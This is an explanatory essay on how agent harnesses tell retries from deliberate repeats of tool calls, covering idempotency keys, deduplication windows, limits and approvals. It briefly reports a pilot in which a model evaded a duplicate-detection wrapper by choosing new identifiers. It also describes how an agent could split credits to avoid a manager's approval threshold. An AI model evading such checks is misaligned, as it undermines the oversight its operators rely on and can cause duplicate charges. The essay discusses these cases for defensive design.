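# When Two Agent Actions Count as the Same Action

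## Why software must tell a repeated action from a new one

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on the world, for instance by sending email or moving money. That software often has to decide whether one action repeats another. If an agent requests the same payment twice, the second request may be a mistake that someone should block. If a manager has approved a payment, the software has to check that the payment about to go out is the one the manager approved. A cap of three payments per customer is ambiguous until someone defines what counts as one payment. Programmers faced the same problem in payment systems and message queues long before agents existed. A language model makes it harder because it can decide on its own to retry and can word the request differently when it does.

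### How an agent acts

A model by itself only produces output. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request with a tool's name and a set of arguments. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, the developer's code runs the request, except for a few tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's servers. The result goes back into the conversation, and the model then writes another call or a final answer.

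The program that drives this loop is the *harness*. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of eleven such programs and defined the harness as everything in an agent except the model. The agent's actions usually reach a service that belongs to someone else, such as a billing system or a mail server. An action's *effect* is a lasting change it makes there, such as a charge or a sent email. The *tool contract* is the tool's guarantees about repeated requests, timing, and ways to check afterwards what happened. Some contracts make repeats harmless. An operation is *idempotent* if doing it many times has the same intended effect as doing it once. For example, setting a support ticket to "closed" is idempotent, but adding a comment to it is not.

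### What a timeout leaves open

When the harness sends a call and no answer comes back, the client stops waiting after some seconds and reports a timeout. Some of these timeouts are false, meaning the request was merely slow. According to *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* in the Amazon Builders' Library, Amazon's engineers choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1 per cent, and set the waiting time to match. At that rate, an agent that made ten thousand calls a day would get about ten false timeouts.

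*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) separates the response channel, which carries what the agent sees, from the effect channel, which is what actually happened on the server. A timeout gives information only about the response channel. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes three situations that can cause one: the call may have failed before it ran, it may still be running, or it may have finished without the result becoming visible. If the call was a credit to a customer, sending it again produces one credit in the first situation and two in the others. Giving up produces no credit in the first situation and one in the others, so neither policy is right in all three.

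A caller can often find out whether a write took effect by querying the service afterward, which is called a *read-back*. But some services show new records only after a delay, and in a *late commit* the request takes effect after the caller has stopped waiting, so even an up-to-date list won't show it if the caller checks too early. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, calls such situations observation-equivalent because, until the effect becomes visible, every query returns the same answer whether the original request failed or is only late.

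AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* notes that it is fairly simple to do something at most once, by sending a single request, or at least once, by resending the request until a confirmation arrives. Doing it exactly once is harder because the service needs a way to recognise when two requests are for the same operation.

### Which layers repeat a call

Several layers of software can send a call again, and they mostly do so without informing one another.

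The lowest layer that can repeat an action is the network client, the code that handles the connection to a service. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that the payments company's Ruby library retries failed requests automatically and attaches an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise the repeat. Not every client attaches such a key. Barbaste and colleagues assign recovery from failures to the harness, the layer above the client, which may rerun a tool before the model receives any error. Workflow engines, which run long jobs step by step, can also repeat a step when they resume a job after a crash. In one such toolkit from AWS, steps run at least once by default, but the sample code for a payment changes that setting to at most once per retry and turns retries off. Message queues can deliver the same message twice even without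 a retry. Finally, the model may write the call again when it reads "timeout" in a result.

Vishnuvardhan Reddy Kaithapuram, who builds agents at Amazon Advertising, describes how duplicates usually happen in Foojay's *Your Agent's Tool Calls Will Run Twice* (2026). A tool makes a change successfully but responds slowly, so the caller records a failure, the runtime retries the step, and the tool makes the same change again. The model made no mistake, but the data is now wrong, and somebody has to find the duplicate and undo it by hand.

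Repeated attempts at different layers also multiply. The Amazon Builders' Library describes a stack of five services that each try a call three times, raising the load on the database at the bottom 243-fold (3 to the fifth power). Similarly, if the client, the harness and the model each attempt a credit three times, the billing service can receive 27 requests for the same credit.

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a unique id on each tool call, which the application uses to match results to requests. The id identifies a piece of the model's output, so it doesn't show whether two calls belong to the same operation. A model that tries an action again writes a new call with a new id, just as it would for a new purpose. A retry inside the network client happens within a single tool call, so it doesn't produce a new id.

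### Kinds, occurrences and attempts

A *retry* is another attempt at an operation that should happen once. A *deliberate repeat* is a new operation that looks like an earlier one, and whoever asked for it wants both to happen.

C. S. Peirce introduced the distinction between types and tokens in 1906. *Types and Tokens* (Liebesman) illustrates it with a note to a child that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if one counts types and four if one counts tokens. Similarly, "give this customer a $20 credit" names a kind of action, and each credit that someone intends is one occurrence of that kind. Software also has to track attempts, since one intended credit may take three. A retry is another attempt at the same credit, but it can produce exactly the same network traffic as a deliberate second credit, which is a new occurrence.

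Philosophers have debated when two descriptions refer to the same action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets out the main positions through Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who moves a lever, thereby pumps water, and thereby poisons a household. Anscombe and Donald Davidson say he performs one action under several descriptions, while Alvin Goldman and Jaegwon Kim, who distinguish actions by their properties, say he performs several. Neither side supplies a rule for duplicates, because their dispute concerns a single episode and a harness has to compare two. But Anscombe also held that an action is intentional only under some of its descriptions, and something similar seems true of approval. A supervisor who approves "$20 for the late parcel" has approved the credit under that description, and may never have considered the exact wording of the note attached to it.

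### Three uses and two errors

Software compares actions for at least three purposes. *Deduplication* stops an operation from taking effect more than once. *Limits* cap how often or how much an agent may act. *Approvals* let an action through because a person, or a rule a person wrote, has permitted it. Harnesses commonly include mechanisms for all three; *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists retry and recovery, safety permissions and budget control among the concerns of harness design. These mechanisms vary greatly in size. Among the systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about a hundred lines, has only a cost limit and a step limit as safety controls, while OpenAI's Codex combines policy rules, a language model that reviews approvals, and operating-system isolation.

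A comparison can mistakenly treat two separate operations as one, which is a *false merge*, or one operation as two, which is a *false split*. How much harm each error does depends on what the comparison is used for.

In deduplication, a false split lets the duplicate through, so the customer receives a second credit or a second email. Reversing it later only partly fixes the problem. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even after a refund, because the customer was still charged. A false merge is hard to notice. Foojay's article describes a legitimate repeat that returns the stored result of the earlier run instead of running again, so the agent receives a success message for an action that never ran.

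With limits, a false split makes retries use up the allowance, so the agent has to stop with its work half done. A false merge lets the agent exceed the limit. With approvals, a false split makes the software ask a person again about something they have already permitted. This takes time, and people who answer the same question all day are likely to stop reading it. A false merge lets the agent take an action that nobody approved.

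No single default is safe for every purpose. If software treats two actions as the same whenever it is unsure, it helps prevent duplicate payments, but it can also let an agent exceed a limit or apply an old approval to a new action. A harness that used one comparison for all three purposes, tuned to prevent duplicate payments, would be unsafe for limits and approvals.

### Five pairs of actions

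In this example, a support agent handles complaints for an online shop. A parcel has arrived late, a manager has approved a $20 credit, and the agent calls the billing tool with the customer's number, the amount "20" and a short apology note. The table lists five ways a second action might relate to a first, and what a sensible person would probably want in each case.

| Pair | What should take effect | What a limit should count | Does the approval carry over? |
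|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The identical call, sent again after a timeout | One credit | One credit | Yes |
| 2. An identical call for a second complaint | Both credits | Two credits | Only if the manager approved such credits in general |
| 3. A retry with a reworded note and "20.00" for "20" | One credit | One credit | Yes, unless the wording matters |
| 4. A $20 refund through another tool, after the credit has gone through | The credit alone, unless someone decides otherwise | $40, if both go out | No |
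| 5. Two $10 credits in place of one of $20 | Both $10 credits | $20 in money, two in number | Probably, if the manager cared about the total |

Almost everyone would give the same answer for pair 1, except when a limit exists to protect the service from overload. Every attempt counts toward such a limit, including repeated attempts at the same credit. For example, the Amazon Builders' Library describes a "token bucket" in the company's client software that allows retries freely while tokens last and then only at a fixed rate.

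The two calls in pair 2 are identical to those in pair 1 but need the opposite treatment, because a second parcel was late and the customer is owed a second credit. In pair 3, the calls differ but request the same operation. The amount is the same, but it is less clear whether a manager's approval of the first note should cover the second. If the customer will read the note and the new version promises free delivery next time, the manager might well want to see it first.

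The uses differ most sharply in pair 4. A customer who gets a credit and then a refund for one late parcel has received $40, so the refund repeats the credit for the purpose of preventing duplicates. But a refund sends money back to a card while a credit stays in the shop's accounts, and a manager who approved one has not approved the other. The refund is not always a mistake, because the customer may have asked for cash instead. In that case, the agent should cancel the credit first.

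In Pair 5, the second $10 credit looks exactly like a retry of the first. If the software blocks it as a duplicate, the customer ends up $10 short. With limits, the opposite problem arises when the software counts two halves of one credit separately. If credits above $15 need a manager's signature, an agent that splits every $20 credit in half will never need one.

### Sameness as an equivalence relation

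A rule for when two actions are the same can sort actions into groups only if it is an *equivalence relation*, which means it meets three conditions. Every action must be the same as itself. If A is the same as B, then B must be the same as A. If A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Any such rule puts each action in exactly one group. Without that, the question "how many different credits has the agent given?" has no definite answer.

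The third condition is the easiest to break. Suppose a harness treats two credits as the same when their amounts are within a dollar of each other, and the agent sends credits of $20.00, $20.80 and $21.60. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third are $1.60 apart. If the harness compares each new call with the latest one, it counts one credit and two repeats. If it compares each with the first, it counts two different credits. Any rule that treats close values as the same carries this risk, because small differences add up.

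The software can dependably avoid it by giving every action one label and calling two actions the same exactly when their labels match. All three conditions then hold automatically, but they guarantee only consistency. A rule that put every action the agent ever took into one group would also be an equivalence relation, and would produce nothing but false merges. In Pair 5, neither $10 credit is the same as the $20 credit, but the two together may be, so a rule that covers this case has to compare groups of calls as well as single ones.

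Approvals only partly fit this pattern. A test for whether two actions are the same is not enough by itself to determine whether an approval for one extends to the other, because that depends on which one was approved. For example, permission to give a customer up to $20 covers a $10 credit, but permission to give up to $10 does not cover a $20 credit.

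## The view that actions are the same when their contents match

The most direct way to label an action is to base the label on the call. On this view, two calls are the same action when they have the same tool and arguments, whatever the agent or the customer intended.

The case for the view is mostly practical. The harness holds every call before it goes out, so it can compare calls on its own. The comparison takes very little time. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a checkpoint that every agent action must pass before it runs. On an ordinary developer's computer, the median time to put an action into standard form was 0.42 milliseconds, and the whole decision took 2.24 milliseconds. The same two calls also always get the same verdict, and anyone who has the log can recompute the labels and find out why the software blocked a call.

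Matching by contents also doesn't require the model to label its own actions, which models may do badly. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports a pilot in which a small model had to attach an identifier to each operation. When the model rewrote code that had failed, it gave the same operation a new identifier. The pilot covered only seventeen episodes and one model. A label computed from the call avoids this problem as long as the arguments stay the same.

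### From a call to a key

The procedure has three steps: put the call into canonical form, hash it, and look up the result.

A *canonical form* is one standard way of writing a call, so that differences in spelling, order or format disappear. Most tool calls are sent as JSON, a text format made of named fields. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, specifies a canonical form for JSON called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. The scheme removes the spaces between elements, sorts the field names alphabetically at every level, and writes each number in one fixed way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002.

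Its purpose is to support digital signatures, so it preserves most things that might carry meaning. It doesn't reorder lists or change text, even where Unicode allows two encodings of the same accented letter. This creates two difficulties for the $20 credit. First, the amount "20" is text, so the number rule doesn't apply and "20.00" remains different. This will be common with money, because Rundgren and colleagues tell designers to write numbers that don't suit JSON's number type as text, and they give amounts of money as an example. Second, JSON has no default values, so a call that leaves out the currency and a call that gives it as "USD" have different canonical forms, even if the billing tool treats them alike.

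Someone therefore has to write extra rules for each tool, such as "read the amount as a decimal" and "fill in the currency", and every program that computes the form must apply the same rules. *RFC 8785* gives an example in which one way of reading the data turns "055" into "55" and adds milliseconds to a time, so two programs handling the same call would get different results.

The second step is to apply a *hash*, a function that turns text of any length into a short string. Identical texts always produce the same string, and with a good function such as SHA-256, different texts almost never do. The harness can then use the string as a key.

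For the third step, AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, guidance for people building agents, recommends looking up the key before running any operation with side effects. If the database holds a successful result, the software returns it. Otherwise it runs the operation and records what happened. The database should create a record only if none exists, so that two retries arriving together can't both create one.

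AWS's *Idempotency*, the manual for a code library that does this, describes how the library handles a function that fails partway. The library marks the record "in progress", runs the function, and then marks the record "complete". A second call that arrives in between gets an error and can be safely retried later. But if the function fails with an unhandled error, the library deletes the record and the next attempt starts from the beginning. This works if the function had not yet changed anything. If it had issued the credit and then failed while writing the email, the customer gets a second credit. As a partial remedy, the manual suggests wrapping only the step that must not repeat.

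A match shows that an identical call was made earlier, but not that it worked. A store inside the billing service can record what ran, but a store in the harness has no result to return after a timeout. The harness then has to either block the second call without knowing whether the first one worked, or use a read-back to check.

### A worked example

Mansoor and colleagues build their key from four things: the agent's identity, the type of action, its arguments, and a "timestamp bucket", which is the clock time rounded down to the start of a fixed window. In the shop example, the key would be

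hash(support agent, issue credit, {customer, amount, note}, window).

Suppose that windows last ten minutes and start on the hour, that the harness computes a fresh key for every call, and that the billing service keeps the store. The table shows three pairs of identical calls.

| First call | Second call | Reason for the second call | Keys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:03:00 | 2:03:30 | Retry after a timeout | Same | One credit, as intended |
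| 2:09:50 | 2:10:20 | Retry after a timeout | Different | Two credits, one too many |
| 2:02:00 | 2:07:00 | A second parcel is late | Same | One credit, one too few |

The second row is a false split, caused only by where the window ended. If first calls arrive at random times, a retry *d* seconds later crosses a boundary with probability *d*/*W*, where *W* is the length of the window and *d* is shorter than *W*. For a 30-second delay and a ten-minute window, the probability is 5 per cent. The third row is a false merge. A deliberate repeat *g* seconds later falls in the same window with probability 1 − *g*/*W*, which is 50 per cent for a gap of five minutes. Lengthening the window to an hour lowers the chance of a false split to below 1 per cent but raises the chance of a false merge to 92 per cent.

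Mansoor and colleagues avoid the boundary problem within their wrapper by computing the key once and reusing it for every attempt. The problem returns when the key has to be recomputed, for instance because the harness restarted or the model wrote the call again.

Another solution is to leave the time out of the key and let each record expire a fixed period after the first call. A quick retry then always matches, but so does every deliberate repeat within the period. The rule is also no longer an equivalence relation. With a five-minute period and identical calls at 2:00, 2:04 and 2:08, the second call repeats the first, but the third counts as new even though it came four minutes after the second. Clock windows sort calls into consistent groups, but the boundaries are arbitrary.

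### Designs in use

AWS tells agent builders to make a key for each request by hashing the workflow ID, the task type and the body of the request. It warns against including timestamps or random identifiers generated at retry time, because the retry then gets a different key from the original. A rounded timestamp is a milder case of the same mistake. The workflow ID identifies the job the agent is working on, so identical requests from two different jobs get different keys.

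Amazon's message queue service, SQS, offers a simpler version. According to AWS's *Exactly-once processing in Amazon SQS*, a queue with content-based deduplication uses a SHA-256 hash of the message body as the deduplication ID and ignores the message's attributes. AWS's *Using the message deduplication ID in Amazon SQS* explains that if a second message with the same ID arrives within five minutes, the queue acknowledges it but doesn't deliver it. In its example, a device in a car sends a message, loses its signal before the acknowledgement arrives, and resends the message after reconnecting. If more than five minutes have passed, the queue accepts the message as new.

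The same page lists cases in which the sender should supply an ID instead of relying on the hash, such as when identical messages must count as separate, or when messages that differ, perhaps because they contain a retry counter, should count as one. AWS suggests content-based deduplication for messages that already have a unique ID in the body, and it attaches a similar condition to its notification service. The hash works in those settings because the sender has already included the operation's identity in the contents.

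In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) let each tool's designer decide which contents count. Each tool's description lists its "idempotency key fields", and the key depends only on those fields. If a call repeats a key within 24 hours, the default period, the tool returns the first result. The system runs in a commercial product for managing work orders and has 85 tools, 40 of which change data. One example call creates a ticket to replace a broken coffee machine at the downtown branch. If the key fields were the branch, the category and the title, a second coffee machine that broke there the same afternoon would not get its own ticket.

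Pan and Hou write that this mechanism eliminates an entire class of data corruption by agents. Their experiment doesn't test that claim, because it didn't measure duplicates. They compared their design with conventional tools on 50 tasks, measuring success, errors, human intervention, speed and cost.

Faramesh goes furthest in ignoring differences of wording. It rewrites each proposed action as a fixed set of fields: who is acting, on which system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, how much the action could affect, and the context. In Fatmi's example, the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production", a call to a "deploy" tool with the environment "prod", and a "release" action with the environment "production" all become the same canonical action with the same hash. Once an action with that hash has run, Faramesh blocks any further copy unless a policy explicitly allows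 repeats.

Comparing canonical forms is still a comparison of contents, because it relies on a fixed vocabulary and fixed rules rather than a judgment of how similar two meanings are. Someone has to decide in advance that "release" means "deploy". In a system where "release" could also mean publishing a version without installing it, that rule would treat two different actions as the same. Fatmi accepts that canonical form cannot resolve ambiguity in an underspecified request.

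Faramesh's test results are impressive but narrow. Ten thousand trials produced a single hash, and when 64 workers submitted a million duplicates of one action, the action never ran twice. But the benchmark treated every request as a duplicate, so if two had been separate credits for separate parcels, it would have counted blocking the second as a success.

### Choosing the fields

Adding a field to the key can only split groups of matching calls, and removing one can only merge them. A key with more fields therefore tends to produce more false splits, and a key with fewer fields more false merges.

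The AWS library manual illustrates this with a function that charges a user for subscribing to a product. If the key covers the whole request, a changed timestamp can cause the user to be charged twice. AWS therefore builds the key from the user and the product alone. But then a second request for a different amount also matches, and the software would return the result of the first. To prevent this, the manual checks the amount separately and raises an error if it has changed. This is a sensible compromise, because the software neither charges the new amount nor reports that it has. Li's test services similarly specify, for each tool, which fields identify what a write is for.

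Trofimov and Novikov provide the best evidence on how the choice works out for agents. They studied recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which agents act by writing code. Sometimes the code failed after some of its changes had gone through, and the agent rewrote it and continued. In 30 of the cases they examined, this recovery caused harmful writes, 132 in total. They then calculated how many of those writes would have matched an earlier successful call in the same run under each of three canonical forms. They also counted matches with writes that the task required.

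| Form | What it compares | Harmful writes matched, of 132 | Required writes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | All arguments except login details | 100 | 250 |
| Lenient | The same, without six option flags | 104 | 254 |
| Ids | Only targets, quantities and amounts | 118 | 254 |

The shortest list of fields caught 18 more harmful writes than the strict form. Thirteen of them came from one task in which the model saved copies of the same address under new names. The table probably undercounts the wanted writes that the shortest list also caught. The ids form leaves out the name and street, so any two new addresses match, but the last column covers only shopping cart changes, so it wouldn't include a second address that the user wanted.

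The strict form's 250 matches with required writes are more troubling. In some of these, the shop had rejected an order and the agent had cleared the cart, so the task required it to add the same product again with an identical call. Changing which arguments are compared can't separate such calls, because the strict form already compares nearly all the arguments.

The results for harmful writes are also an upper limit, because Trofimov and Novikov made the comparison after the fact, and a real agent might change its arguments when the software blocked a call. Even so, the strict form matched every harmful write in only 14 of the 30 recoveries, and the ids form in 18. Some of the other recoveries involved first-time mistakes, such as ordering the wrong product, which no test for repeats could catch.

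### Why comparing calls cannot reveal a deliberate repeat

The cart example is an instance of a general argument, which the first two pairs of actions make plain.

1. In both pairs, the second call is identical to the first, byte for byte.
2. In pair 1 the second call should have no further effect, and in pair 2 it should.
3. A function always gives the same output for the same input.
4. Therefore any function of the two calls alone gives the same verdict on both pairs, and is wrong about one of them.

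The argument applies to any function that compares only the two calls, whether it's a hash or a language model. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a rule that blocks identical calls with probability *p* wrongly blocks a fraction *p* of deliberate repeats and wrongly passes a fraction 1 − *p* of retries, so the two error rates always add up to one. Knowing whether the first credit went through wouldn't be enough either, because even if it did, the customer may be owed another.

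One could reject the second premise and rule that no customer may have two identical credits in a day. A similar rule is reasonable for some tools. Few people need two identical password-reset emails within a minute, and anyone who does can ask again. But for credits, the rule changes what customers receive to suit the software.

The other replies accept the argument and give the software something besides the two calls.

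**Adding context.** The added information has to differ between operations but stay the same across attempts at one operation. The workflow ID that AWS recommends meets both conditions if each complaint starts its own workflow. If a customer reports both late parcels in one conversation, however, the two credits share an ID, and if a crashed job restarts under a new ID, the retry looks like a new operation. An order number works better, because the two parcels presumably have different numbers. It still wouldn't distinguish two justified credits for the same order, and if the model has to fill it in, the method depends on the model after all. An identifier that met both conditions in every case would identify the operation itself, and whoever supplied it would be declaring which requests belong together, as a caller does with an idempotency key.

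**Shortening the window** works if retries come quickly and deliberate repeats come slowly. Network clients usually retry within seconds, but a workflow engine may resume a job hours after a crash, and an agent working through complaints may issue two legitimate credits within a minute. When the two kinds of delay overlap, every window gets some cases wrong. There is also no standard length to copy, since the default windows in the designs above range from five minutes in SQS to an hour in the AWS library and 24 hours in Pan and Hou's system.

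When contents match, the system can ask the model or a person instead of blocking the action automatically. This does escape the argument, because the answer is new information, but it can produce too many questions. In Trofimov and Novikov's data, the content keys matched roughly 850 successful writes that did no harm and 100 to 118 harmful ones, so nearly nine in ten questions would have concerned a harmless action. Asking makes more sense for a few high-stakes tools, such as those that move money, than for everything an agent does. The model also may not be the right one to ask. In the pilot, the wrapper reported a conflict three times when the model repeated finished work, and each time the model got around it by choosing a new identifier.

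### The five pairs

The table below applies a fairly good content key to the five pairs. The key consists of the tool, the customer and the amount as a decimal, but not the note. The window is long enough to cover both calls in each pair.

| Pair | Do the keys match? | What takes effect | What a limit counts | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identical retry | Yes | Right: one credit | Right: one | Right: carries over |
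| 2. Identical call for a second complaint | Yes | Wrong: second credit blocked | Wrong: one, not two | Wrong if the manager approved a single credit |
| 3. Reworded retry | Yes | Right: one credit | Right: one | Right, unless the wording matters |
| 4. Refund after a credit | No | Wrong: both go out | Right if it adds up the money: $40 | Right: needs a new one |
| 5. Two $10 credits for one of $20 | Only with each other | Wrong: customer is $10 short | Wrong: one, not two | Probably wrong: asks again about an approved total |

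The result for pair 3 depends on leaving the note out of the key. If the key included the note, the retry would count as a new action and the customer would get $40. Leaving the note out also means that the manager's approval automatically covers the new note.

In pair 4, the keys differ because the tools differ. A designer could add a Faramesh-style rule that maps credits and refunds to one operation called "compensate the customer". The duplicate check would then stop the refund, but if the harness used the same key for approvals, permission to give a credit would also cover a refund. The harness therefore needs a separate list of fields for each purpose. Even separate lists wouldn't handle pair 5, where the harness has to compare groups of calls.

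## The view that the caller should declare which requests are one operation

A service can't tell a retry from a deliberate repeat by comparing the two calls, but the caller often knows which it is. On this view, the caller should create an identifier for each operation, called an *idempotency key*, and send it with the first request and every retry. The service then treats requests from the same caller with the same key as one operation.

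*Patterns of Service-oriented Architecture* (2017), from the engineering blog of the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, treats a key as, in effect, the caller's instruction to handle a request like any other the caller has sent with that key. The key can be a random string because it doesn't have to describe the operation. The two otherwise identical credits for two late parcels now have different keys, while a retry has the same key as the original request. Since each key is a label, the rule is also an equivalence relation, at least for as long as the service stores the keys.

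### Featonby's two servers

Malcolm Featonby, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, makes the best-known case for this view in *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* (2021), an article in the Amazon Builders' Library. He describes a program that must start exactly one copy of a workload and can't tell whether its request succeeded. The program could check what is running, but that takes a lot of code for a rare event. Even if it found the workload, another process might have started it.

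Featonby considers letting the service hash the parameters and treat identical requests as duplicates. He thinks this might be reasonable when two requests to create the same table in DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, arrive close together. It might not be reasonable for EC2, which rents out virtual servers, because a customer may want two identical servers. Amazon therefore prefers an identifier that the caller provides.

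The identifier has two other uses. It appears in the service's logs, so an auditor can see what the caller intended. EC2 also attaches the identifier to the server it creates, so a program that finds a server running can check whether its own request started that server.

For this to work, the service has to record the key and do the work as one all-or-nothing step. If it recorded the key and then crashed before starting the server, every retry would look like a duplicate and the customer would never get a server. If it started the server first and crashed before recording the key, a retry would start a second one.

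Featonby also argues that a retry should get a reply that means the same as the original. An "already exists" error would prevent a duplicate, but the caller wouldn't know who had created the server, and its program might take a different code path. An agent that reads "already exists" might even pick a new name and create a second server.

His hardest case is a retry that arrives late. A customer starts a server and shuts it down, and then a delayed copy of the original request reaches EC2. EC2 returns the old server's details, with the status "terminated". It doesn't start a new server, because the operation has already happened once, even though the server it created is gone.

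### How Stripe handles a key

Stripe's payment service has the most fully documented version of the mechanism. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* suggests a random key of up to 255 characters, which the caller sends in a header, a labelled line that accompanies a web request.

Once Stripe starts carrying out the first request, it saves the response, even if it is an error. If it rejects the request before that point, for instance because a parameter is invalid, it saves nothing and the caller can try again. When the same key arrives again with the same parameters, Stripe returns the saved response. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, it also adds a header that marks the response as a replay.

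If the retry arrives while the first request is still running, Stripe returns a conflict error. The caller should wait and send the same key again, because a new key could start a second operation.

If a caller reuses a key with changed parameters, Stripe returns a different error. Stripe's *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* dates this rule to the API version of September 2015. Until then, Stripe returned an error only when a caller reused a key at a different endpoint, the address for a different type of request.

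Stripe keeps each key for at least 24 hours and may then delete it, after which the same request counts as new. A caller that still has no answer after 24 hours should stop retrying, with either the old key or a new one, and find out what happened.

Suppose the shop's billing service followed these rules. The table traces five requests for the same customer.

| Time | Request | Key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
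| Monday 2:00 | $20 for the first parcel | A | Credit issued, but the response is lost |
| Monday 2:01 | The same, as a retry | A | Saved response, no new credit |
| Monday 2:05 | $25 for the first parcel | A | Error |
| Monday 2:10 | $20 for the second parcel | B | Second credit issued |
| Wednesday 2:00 | $20 for the first parcel, as a retry | A | Possibly a third credit |

The requests at 2:01 and 2:10 could be identical apart from the key.

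In Stripe's API v1, if a request fails with a server error, Stripe saves the error and returns it on every retry with the same key, even though the operation may have taken effect. The caller can't finish the operation with that key, and a new key risks a duplicate, so the caller has to investigate. In *Idempotency: The is_transient property*, Brandur Leach, who wrote Stripe's earlier explanation of idempotency, distinguishes two kinds of error. Some come from the request itself, such as an invalid name, and will recur on every retry, so saving them does no harm. Others come from the state of the system at that moment, and saving them can preserve a failure that a retry would have fixed.

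Stripe's newer API v2 is closer than v1 to what an agent needs when it retries. According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, if the first request succeeded, Stripe changes nothing further and returns an up-to-date response. If it failed or only partly succeeded, Stripe runs the failed work again. A v2 key therefore identifies an operation the caller wants completed, rather than one attempt and its outcome, as in v1. Keys also last 30 days instead of 24 hours and cover deletions.

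If the caller leaves out the key in v2, Stripe generates a new one for each request, so these keys can't link two requests that the caller sends separately.

### Where the rules differ

EC2 calls its key a client token and accepts one on several dozen kinds of request. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* explains that a retry with changed parameters fails unless the caller changes the region or the availability zone, a subdivision of a region. The token then counts as new. AWS recommends tying requests to a zone, because a request for the whole region can fail when one of its zones is down. But if an agent's request to start a server times out in one zone, the agent may try the next zone with the same token. If the first request did go through, the agent now has two servers.

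Google's rule for its own interfaces, *Request identification* (AIP-155), is looser. A service may offer an optional request ID, and if it does, the ID must guarantee idempotency. The service can honour IDs for any reasonable period. If someone has changed the resource since the first request, the service may return the resource's current state instead of the original response.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on a common version. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) defines the header and related errors. Version 08, dated 22 October 2026, is still a working group draft and expires on 25 April 2027. Stripe, Adyen and WorldPay already use the header name, but PayPal uses a different one and Square puts the key in the request body. A harness that attaches keys therefore has to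 know each service's convention. It also has to know whether the service uses keys at all, since Jena and colleagues warn that a client can't assume a server will respect one.

The draft also lets a service compute a *fingerprint* of each request, either from the whole content or from selected fields. If a request reuses a key but has a different fingerprint, the service should return an error. This is the content comparison from the previous section, but here a match doesn't make two requests the same operation. The comparison only detects when a caller has used one key for two different requests.

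The fingerprint is optional, but a service without one might return a saved response for the wrong amount, an error that the AWS library's separate check prevents. A service that fingerprints the whole request would reject the retry with the reworded note in pair 3. Fingerprinting only the customer and the amount, read as a decimal, avoids both problems.

| Rule | Where a key counts | How long | Reply to a repeat | Changed contents |
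|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe API v1 | One account | At least 24 hours | Saved response, even an error | Error |
| Stripe API v2 | One API within one account or sandbox | 30 days | Updated response; failed work runs again | Not specified in the overview |
| EC2 | One region or zone | The server's lifetime plus an interval | Same meaning, current status | Error, unless the region or zone changed |
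| Google AIP-155 | Not specified | Any reasonable period | Earlier response or current state | Not specified |
| IETF draft 08 | The service decides | The service decides and should publish it | Response consistent with a completed request | Error |

### Keys taken from a place in a workflow

A random key helps only if the caller still has it when retrying. The client libraries of AWS and Stripe can make keys and reuse them for their own retries, but the key is lost if the program crashes. Stripe therefore tells developers whose programs retry after a restart to save the key themselves.

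*Durable execution* systems do this systematically. They run a program as a series of steps and save the result of each. After a crash, they rerun the program from the beginning, but return the saved result of each finished step instead of repeating the step.

A gap remains when a worker completes a step but crashes just before reporting it. Temporal, a company that makes such a system, gives the example of a payment in its *Activity Definition*. The system has no record of the payment, so it runs the step again. Temporal suggests giving the payment service a key made of the workflow's run ID and the step's ID. Every attempt at the step then has the same key, and no other run can produce it. This works only if the step ID is unique within the run. A developer noticed that Temporal's documentation allows a run to reuse a step ID, and asked on the company's forum, *Is a system generated activity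 id suitable to use as an idempotency key?*

AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes a similar method for durable functions on Lambda, AWS's service for running code on demand. One step generates the key and the next makes the payment. The first step's result is recorded, so a replay reuses the same key. A random key generated outside any step would change on each replay.

On Lambda, the caller can also give a whole run a name that serves as its key. AWS explains that starting a run with an existing name and the same input returns the existing run, whether or not it has finished. Using the same name with different input produces an error. After the retention period ends, reusing the name starts a new run.

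A key based on position is attractive for agents mainly because it doesn't depend on the call's arguments. *Exactly once was hard before your agent could retry itself* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, recommends combining the workflow ID, the step number and the tool's name. The key then stays the same however the model rewords its call, so the retry in pair 3 matches the original.

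If the service also fingerprints the note, it will reject that retry. The safest solution is for the harness to save the first version of the call and resend it unchanged. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) goes further and proposes recording every model output and tool response in a task, so that a replay doesn't have to call the model again.

Someone also has to decide how much work one key covers. tianpan.co's *Agent Idempotency* (2026) points out that if a whole workflow shares one key, the agent can't retry a single step. If each step has its own key, a second run skips the finished steps but may continue with outdated information.

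### What happens when the agent replans

A step number identifies an operation only as long as the plan stays the same. In an ordinary program the order of steps is in the code, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. If the harness loses the record of those choices, or the agent changes its plan, step 2 of the new plan may be unrelated to step 2 of the old one.

For example, suppose the shop owes two customers, Ana and Ben, $20 each, and one job covers both. The agent looks up the orders in step 1 and credits Ana in step 2. Then the harness crashes. When the harness restarts the job under the same workflow ID, the model deals with Ben first.

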